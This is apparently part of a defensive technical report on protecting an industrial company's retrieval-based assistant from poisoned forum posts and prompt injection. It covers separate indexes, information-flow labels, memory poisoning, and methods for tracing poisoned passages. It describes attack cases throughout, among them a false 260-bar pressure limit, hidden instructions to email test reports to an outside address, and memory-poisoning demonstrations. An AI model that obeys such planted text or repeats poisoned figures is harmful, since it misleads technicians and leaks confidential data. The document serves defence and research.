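In a shared index, five forum posts can fill all five retrieval slots and push out both A40 manuals. Separate indexes prevent this because each returns its own best chunks. *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval* (2026) uses the same arrangement for construction documents that contradict one another. Its system sends the question to several smaller indexes, takes the top-k results from each and reranks each list separately.

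According to a summary by the security vendor Indusface, OWASP warns in its 2025 list of risks against mixing external, internal and user-written content in one index without isolation. But splitting the index achieves little if the system puts the results from each index into the same prompt. Keldmoor also needs a rule for choosing which index to answer from.

| Rule | Answer about the A40 after a false forum post | Main cost |
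|---|---|---|
| Give the model both lists | 210 or 260 bar, depending on the model | Little protection |
| Use public text only when internal text has no answer | 210 bar | A revised limit stays out until somebody updates the service manual |
| Answer from each index separately and show any disagreement | 210 bar from the manual and 260 from the forum, with a warning | Twice as many model calls, and a technician who has to stop and ask |

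The second rule suits most of Keldmoor's questions. The system would answer the 105 contested questions in the overlap count from internal text. It would do the same for the 360 questions without public chunks, wherever internal files can answer them, even if an attacker later wrote a page that matched the question perfectly. The 35 questions that only public text answers would be as exposed as before.

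The system needs a way to decide whether the internal text answers a question. A similarity score is a poor guide, because a chunk about repainting the A40 may score well on a question about its pressure limit. It's better to have a model read only the internal chunks and report whether they contain the answer. That adds a model call, but public text can't influence the decision.

The supplier's manual is hard to sandbox because it is public, but Keldmoor relies on it more than on its own staff's notes about the A40. Keldmoor could copy each reviewed version into the internal index to keep revised limits available, but this would also give internal status to any false figure the reviewer missed. A trust tier on each chunk helps here only if the copied chunks keep their original tier.

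An internal index may also contain malicious text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider the risk from a shop support chatbot's internal documents low, provided that these don't include product reviews, but suggest that a large store could still use an injection detector. The company could presumably identify the employee responsible for an attack from an internal file, which is seldom possible with a forum post.

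### Limits on tools, network access and memory

If Keldmoor lets its assistant order parts and email files to customers, a hidden instruction in a public page could make it do either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Keldmoor can enforce this rule in ordinary software outside the model, so the rule holds even when the model obeys the attacker.

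One method is to label all data with who may read it and who could have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for text made from two sources, *x* and *y*:

$$\text{readers}(xy)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y),\qquad \text{writers}(xy)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y)$$

Suppose only Keldmoor's engineers may read a test report, but anyone may post on the forum. Only engineers may then read an answer that draws on both, and anyone could have influenced it. Before each tool call, the software applies two rules. It allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data, and it releases information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for AI agents, applies the same two rules.

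These rules can make an assistant nearly useless, because once a forum chunk enters the conversation, every later decision rests partly on untrusted text. At Keldmoor, 28% of questions bring up a public chunk. If questions are independent, 0.72⁵, or 19%, of five-question conversations would still have their tools at the end. Using internal text first could cut the 28% to as little as 7%, in which case about 70% would.

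Another remedy is to split the work between two models. One plans the actions and never receives untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools, and its results go into sealed variables that the planner can pass on without reading. *Trident* (2026) treats all free text as untrusted and sealed by default. The planner can get short, bounded answers about it, and a payment rule may accept an amount from an untrusted invoice if the amount is under a cap.

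FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines labels with sealed variables. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injected instructions succeeded against a basic agent without the rules, and none succeeded with them. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
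|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, completing 54–68% of tasks in each group. Both models are old, and current ones would probably handle sealed variables better. But some of the loss is unavoidable, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are designed to prevent.

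Keldmoor may not be able to buy such a design. According to Sophos, a security company, no mainstream agent software has adopted the patterns in CaMeL, a 2025 system in which a model plans by writing a program. Sophos recommends assuming that an attacker will take control of the model, and limiting the damage with isolated passwords, filtered outgoing traffic and human approval. Approval is the weakest of these because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note, tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The cheapest solution for Keldmoor is to use two assistants, one that reads public text and has no tools, and another that can order parts but searches only the internal index.

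Network limits also have to cover the browser where the technician reads answers. An answer can include an image whose web address contains confidential data, and the browser sends that address to an outside server as soon as it loads the image. The answer window should therefore not load outside images.

### Why a false answer leaves the sandbox

All these restrictions limit what poisoned text can make the system do. A false pressure limit causes harm through the answer that the system is built to give a technician, so it can cause harm even if the system has no tools, network connection or memory.

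By default, Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as having no consequences, so no rule applies to it. They also state that they don't protect against attacks that only alter text, such as an injected instruction to recommend a particular place to visit. Their count of zero successful attacks depends on this choice. With the rules on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded about 20 successful attacks against the basic agent. The team read them and excluded them all, in some cases because the attack had only changed text.

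Other designs have the same gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to a plan before it reads a calendar, then emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents. They make the same point about agents that write a program first, citing CaMeL as an example. Three of CaMeL's developers (Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr) also co-wrote the Beurer-Kellner paper.

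Restricting the form of the output is only a partial defence. If the model that reads public text may return only a number, it can't pass on a hidden instruction, but it can still return a false figure, such as 260, from a poisoned page.

Costa and colleagues suggest using the labels to show users which parts of an answer rest on untrusted text, or to block those parts, though they expect blocking to make the system much less useful. Keldmoor could block those parts in answers about pressure limits and show a warning on the rest, but users will soon stop noticing a warning that appears on 28% of answers.

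### Saved memory, summaries and staff

Poisoned text can also affect conversations after the one in which the model read it. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 analysis by Faizan for the security company Forcepoint, describes an assistant that reads a travel page with hidden text naming a false emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this as a useful fact and, a month later, recommends the attacker's company when the user asks what to do about a cancelled flight. Faizan illustrates the scenario with a short simulation but doesn't measure how often it would work.

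TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that MINJA, a similar attack presented in 2025, got false records into an agent's memory over 95% of the time and achieved its aim over 70% of the time. It adds that later researchers considered the test conditions idealised. MINJA's attacker also has to send the agent questions, which Keldmoor's login prevents. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* describes a demonstration by the security group Unit 42 that is closer to Keldmoor's situation. The victim gave an Amazon agent the address of a malicious page. The page's instructions passed into the session summary and from there into long-term memory, and days later the agent sent out the victim's data.

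Faizan proposes scoring each memory before the assistant saves it. The score rises by 30 points for wording that tries to shape future behaviour, 30 for an unfamiliar company or contact, 40 for contradicting an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as banking. A plain statement that the A40's limit is 260 bar would get 40 points if the assistant had already saved a limit of 210 bar, and none from these four checks if it hadn't. Pressure limits aren't on Faizan's list of sensitive subjects, so Keldmoor would have to add them. Faizan would also hold contradictory memories until the user confirms one, but a technician who asks for the limit probably can't confirm it.

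A simpler option would be for Keldmoor's assistant to save nothing from a conversation in which it has read public text, though technicians would sometimes have to repeat themselves. If Keldmoor wants the assistant to remember more, PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, also copied from ATLAS, recommends validating each update externally and checking retrieved memories before the agent acts on them.

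Summaries are a less obvious way for false text to enter the internal index. Suppose the assistant writes a weekly digest of common faults, and Keldmoor stores it with its internal files. If one answer that week gave 260 bar, the digest may repeat it. The false limit is then in the internal index, where the rule that protects pressure questions favours it. Applying the label formula fixes this, because a summary is then only as trusted as its least trusted source. *Trident* enforces this by making everything derived from a text keep that text's label. Software can carry the label over to the digest, but not to an answer that a technician pastes into a service ticket. Keldmoor should leave pasted answers out of the index or have an engineer check them first.

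The last route is the technician, who may charge the A40 to 260 bar within minutes of reading the answer. Technicians also pass numbers on to colleagues and write them on machines. No software boundary covers these actions. For facts that are dangerous to get wrong, Keldmoor can have the assistant show the service manual page instead of its own wording, and require the technician to compare the page with the plate on the vessel.

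### A false limit and a hidden instruction

Suppose an attacker posts on the forum that the A40's limit is 260 bar. The isolated extractor passes the post on because the file is harmless. The replay flags it because the pressure question is in the log, and a reviewer rejects it. If the log had not contained that question, the post would have entered the public index, but the internal-first rule would still have produced 210 bar from the service manual. Without that rule, the model might have answered 260 bar, and restricting its tools would not have prevented this.

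Suppose a page instructs the model to email Keldmoor's test reports to an outside address. The extractor passes this on too. The replay could easily miss it, because the answer may still be 210 bar while the model tries to send a file. Keldmoor's test copy therefore needs dummy tools, which record each attempted call but send nothing. One clean run is weak evidence that the model is safe. Eric's model ignored the hostile instruction in all five runs that included it, but by the earlier formula for zero results, the true rate at which it obeys could still be as high as 45%. If the instruction gets through, the limits on tools stop it, because the assistant either has no way to send email or is not allowed to send the reports to that address.

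| Measure | False limit of 260 bar | Hidden instruction to send out a file |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated file opener | No effect | No effect, unless the file also attacks the extractor |
| Quarantine index and replay | Caught if someone replays the question and checks the change | Caught only if the test records tool calls and the model obeys during the test |
| Separate indexes, internal text first | Blocked when internal text has the answer | Blocked when internal text has the answer |
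| Limits on tools, network and memory | No effect on the answer, but can keep it out of memory | Blocked, even if the model obeys |

The two attacks can overlap. For example, a hidden instruction might only tell the model to disregard the service manual and answer 260 bar. An injection filter may catch this prompt injection, but for sandboxing it is equivalent to the false limit, because it changes only the answer.

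## Tracing a false answer to its source and removing it

Suppose the assistant tells a Keldmoor technician that the A40's limit is 260 bar. The technician sees 210 on the vessel's plate and reports the answer. Keldmoor should suspend answers about the A40's pressure at once, before it knows what went wrong. It can then work through these steps:

1. Save the question, the answer, the retrieved chunks and the index version before the next crawl changes them.
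2. Ask the supplier's engineer which figure is false.
3. Find the chunk or chunks that caused the answer.
4. Find everything else from the same origin.
5. Block the source, then remove its text and every copy.
6. Rebuild the index and repeat the question.
7. Tell everyone who may have relied on the answer.

If somebody may already be in danger, Keldmoor should send warnings before it finishes the other steps. If the log shows that nine other technicians received the 260 bar answer, a manager should phone them that morning and ask whether they charged a vessel to that pressure and whom they told. The log won't show who heard the number from a colleague, so Keldmoor should also search its service tickets and send a notice to the whole service team. In the notice, it should request an engineer's inspection of any A40 charged above 210 bar, because correcting the answer doesn't make an overcharged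 vessel safe.

The second step is needed because tracing methods assume that the reported answer is false. A technician who believed the forum post could honestly report the correct answer, 210 bar, as a mistake, and a tracing tool would then point to the two manuals. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Who Taught the Lie?* that an attacker could deliberately file such reports to get genuine documents removed, and they recommend that a person verify reports.

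### Records to keep in advance

Most of these steps fail if Keldmoor starts logging only after the report.

| Record | What Keldmoor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Exact question, earlier turns of the conversation, answer, time and user | Repeating the question and warning the technician |
| Index version | Searching the store as it was at the time |
| The 20 candidates with their scores and text, and which five reached the model | Finding the cause |
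| Model version, settings and system prompt | Reproducing the answer |
| Each chunk's page, author, collection date, hash and approval | Finding other text from the same origin |
| Every summary, stored answer or saved memory that used the chunk | Removing the copies |

The log should hold the chunks' text as well as their identifiers, because an identifier may point to different text after the next crawl. This takes little space, since twenty chunks of about 1,200 characters come to 24 kilobytes per question, or less than 9 gigabytes a year at 1,000 questions a day. The log contains the false text, so Keldmoor must keep it out of the knowledge base.

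### Removing one passage at a time

Keldmoor first asks the model the question without any retrieved passages. If it still answers 260 bar, the error probably comes from the model and not the store. In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, this check correctly identified 97% of ordinary errors.

If the error disappears, the simplest way to find the cause is leave-one-out. Keldmoor removes one passage, asks again, and measures how much less likely the false answer becomes. If *p(a | T)* is the probability that the model gives answer *a* from the set of passages *T*, the score of passage *t<sub>i</sub>* is

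$$s_i=p(a\mid T)-p(a\mid T\setminus\{t_i\})$$

The other four passages stay the same. If the retriever replaced the removed passage with a new one, Keldmoor couldn't tell whether the removal or the replacement had affected the answer. If the model's provider doesn't report probabilities, Keldmoor can run each version 50 times and count how often the answer is 260 bar.

The table shows two invented cases. In the first, the fifth passage is a harmless thread about leaks, and the model answers 260 bar with probability 0.80. In the second, the fifth passage is another post with the same false limit, and the probability of that answer is 0.94.

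| Passage removed | Probability left, one false post | Score | Probability left, two false posts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service manual | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Supplier's manual | 0.87 | −0.07 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| False forum post | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Maintenance plan | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Fifth passage | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

A single false post is easy to identify as the cause. The manuals have negative scores because removing them makes the false answer more likely. When there are two false posts, neither gets a high score, because removing one leaves the other to produce the false answer, 260 bar. Removing both would lower the probability of that answer to about 0.02.

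Wang, Zou and colleagues measured this weakness in *TracLLM* (2025). They planted five texts per question, most of which could cause the false answer on their own, and retrieved 50 passages. On Natural Questions, leave-one-out identified only 24% of the planted texts. Giving the model one passage at a time and checking whether it produced the false answer identified 87%.

But testing passages one at a time fails when they mislead only in combination, as in the InceptionRAG attack. For example, one post might say that A40s with a blue cap are rated for 260 bar, and another that all new A40s have a blue cap. Together they imply a false limit of 260 bar for a new A40, which neither post states by itself.

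| Planted text | Remove one passage at a time | Test each passage alone |
|---|---|---|
| One false post | Identifies it | Identifies it |
| Two posts, either of which is enough | Misses both | Identifies both |
| Two posts that mislead only together | Identifies both | Misses both |

Keldmoor's model receives only five chunks, so the company can simply test all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With 50 passages there would be about 10¹⁵. A common alternative is the Shapley value, which adds the passages one by one and averages each one's effect over all *n*! possible orders:

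$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[p(a\mid B_i^{\pi}\cup\{t_i\})-p(a\mid B_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here *B<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the set of passages that come before *t<sub>i</sub>* in order *π*. If either of two posts is enough to produce the false answer, the first in the order gets the credit. If both are necessary, the second gets it. In both cases, each post gets half the credit when averaged over the possible orders, so neither is overlooked.

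Shapley values are slow to estimate for long contexts. TracLLM speeds this up by scoring groups of passages, discarding the lower-scoring groups, and splitting the rest until only single passages remain. It identified 89% of the planted texts on Natural Questions but took 144 seconds per question, compared with under two seconds for testing each passage alone. The extra time is hard to justify unless several passages might have jointly caused the false answer. Wang and colleagues also used TracLLM to trace a real public source, the Reddit joke that led Google's AI Overviews to suggest putting glue in pizza sauce.

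### Faster and more automatic tracing

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) finds planted texts using the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word of the answer draws on each token in a passage. Most of these weights are noise, so AttnTrace averages only the highest ones in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same answer. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, which are less likely to contain all the planted texts. On HotpotQA it identified 95% of the planted texts in about 10 seconds per question, while TracLLM identified 80% and took over 100 seconds. An operator who rents a closed model can use an open one to compute the attention weights.

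However, both tools returned exactly five passages per question in this comparison, the same number the attacker had planted. A real defender doesn't know how many were planted. If Keldmoor asked for the five most influential of its five chunks, it would get all of them, including any legitimate ones.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first tracing system for RAG. After a user reports an answer, RAGForensics retrieves the top five texts and has a language model judge whether each one encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do, retrieves again, and stops once it has found five harmless texts, so it doesn't need to know how many texts were poisoned. It was 97.4–99.6% accurate against three attacks on three question sets.

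RAGForensics did much worse when Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested it on attacks whose texts contain instructions, because the instructions also misled the judging model. Against one of these attacks, Phantom, it missed 79% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions, and the attack still succeeded for 90% of questions after the clean-up. Such misses also undermine the tool's check for ordinary errors. It repeats the question after removing the texts it found and rules out an attack if the answer hasn't changed, but the answer would also stay the same if the tool had missed the poison.

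RAGOrigin, the system in *Who Taught the Lie?*, first looks further down the ranking, because a planted text in sixth place will move up once the texts above it are removed. It takes the ranked texts five at a time and asks the question with each set, until half of the sets tried do not produce the false answer. It then scores every text it tested on three measures: its similarity to the question, how well a small model can predict the question from it, and how strongly it leads that model to the false answer. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, divides the texts into two groups by average score, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

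RAGOrigin was 97–100% accurate against nine attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. Two older methods that measure only a passage's contribution to the answer were less accurate on Natural Questions, at 64–76% for ContextCite and 53–69% for AttriBoT.

The team also tested pairs of texts that mislead only together, and RAGOrigin's accuracy was still 96–100%. But they put the target question at the start of each text, and two of the three measures give higher scores to texts closer to the question. The test is therefore little evidence of how well RAGOrigin would trace a false answer to two ordinary posts about blue caps.

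Another weakness is that RAGOrigin always splits texts into a poisoned group and a harmless one. When restricted to the top five texts, it missed 48% of PoisonedRAG's poisoned texts, probably because all five were often poisoned and it still put some in the harmless group. If a false answer came from an ordinary mistake instead of poisoning, it could label some clean texts as poisoned. An engineer should read the texts it flags before anyone deletes them.

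Neither RAGForensics nor RAGOrigin can trace untargeted poisoning, which causes varied wrong answers instead of one answer the attacker chose. RAGOrigin also doesn't handle multi-turn conversations, in which an earlier answer may have introduced the false figure.

TRACE needs no report, because it looks for suspicious agreement among the retrieved passages before the model answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how sensitive the model is to each token's embedding *x<sub>i</sub>*:

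$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2$$

Here *y* is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means a small change to the token would strongly affect how likely the model is to begin its reply that way. In the balanced setting, TRACE finds influential words or phrases that recur in at least four of the five passages, then repeats the measurement with each of these as *y*. It detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks, with false alarms on 13% of clean questions. On 17 questions where at least three legitimate passages supported the same answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%.

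Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen and say it isn't suited to single planted documents, so it would miss a lone forum post about the A40. For this incident, Keldmoor would do better to test its 32 combinations and then read the candidates ranked sixth to twentieth.

### Everything else from the same origin

The chunk that caused the answer leads to a page, an account and a collection date. Keldmoor should search the index for other chunks from that page and account, for pages that copy or cite it, and for any text that gives the A40's limit as something other than 210 bar. It should also read the account's posts on other subjects, because someone who planted a false pressure limit may also have planted a false bolt torque that nobody has reported yet.

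Tracing methods start from one question, so they are poorly suited to attacks on many questions at once. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of 64 attack studies targeted a broad range of future questions or stored records, but only 2 of 56 defence studies addressed such attacks. Searching by origin helps because it doesn't require knowing which questions the attacker targeted.

### Copies that remain after deletion

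Eric tested what happens when an operator withdraws a document but doesn't rebuild the index. The approved version of an invented refund policy allowed 30 days, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. After Eric withdrew the edit, the system still retrieved the 180-day version and passed it to the model in all five queries. After the index was rebuilt, it did so in none of five queries.

The August 2026 experiment used only 20 runs, one test document and one model, and it retrieved text by word matching instead of embeddings. The five queries differed only in the model's random seed, which had no effect on retrieval, so they amount to little more than one observation. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how often real systems have this problem. Eric suggests several ordinary causes of the problem, including failed rebuilds, blocked queues and caches that keep data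 too long.

Keldmoor has more copies to deal with than Eric's test did.

| Copy | How 260 bar could return | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | The retriever searches these, not the original page | Delete them by source and rebuild |
| Stored answers | The assistant reuses an answer when someone repeats a question | Clear every answer that used the chunk |
| Summaries and extracted facts | The weekly fault digest repeats the figure | Delete them and write new ones from clean text |
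| Saved memories | The assistant recalls the figure in a later conversation | Delete memories from the affected conversations |
| Backups and test copies | An engineer restores one | Apply the list of blocked sources after every restore |

Keldmoor has to block the forum thread before deleting anything, or that night's crawl will collect it again. Blocking only the text's hash wouldn't stop a slightly reworded repost. Restoring last week's index would be quicker than a rebuild, but could also bring back a pressure limit the supplier has since lowered. It's safer to build a clean index alongside the old one and switch over in a single step.

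Keldmoor then repeats the technician's exact question and several rewordings. This time the retriever should fill the empty places, so that engineers can see whether another false post moves up. They should check the 20 candidates as well as the answers. A few correct answers are only weak evidence that the chunk is gone, but the list of candidates shows directly whether it is still there.

### Correcting the public page

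Cleaning its own index protects only Keldmoor, and other companies may be collecting the same thread. Keldmoor should save a dated copy of the thread as evidence, then ask the forum's moderators to correct or remove the post. A photograph of the A40's plate or a letter from the supplier would help, since moderators probably can't judge a pressure limit. It may be better for the supplier to make the request, because the attacker would learn from a public complaint by Keldmoor that its assistant uses posts from the forum.

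If the false figure is on the supplier's own website, Keldmoor should phone the supplier immediately, because an intruder may still have access and every customer is at risk. If a stranger has bought a lapsed domain, there may be no honest owner to contact, so Keldmoor should make its block on the domain permanent.

If the search by origin found only one bad post, blocking the thread and the account may be enough. If it found that several accounts posted the same figure, Keldmoor may have to suspend the whole forum, including its fault reports.

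The block should stay in place until an engineer has checked the text the system extracts from the corrected page. A moderator might cross out "260 bar" and write "210 bar" beside it, which is clear to a human visitor. But text extraction can drop the strikethrough, leaving a chunk that gives both limits with no sign of which one is wrong.
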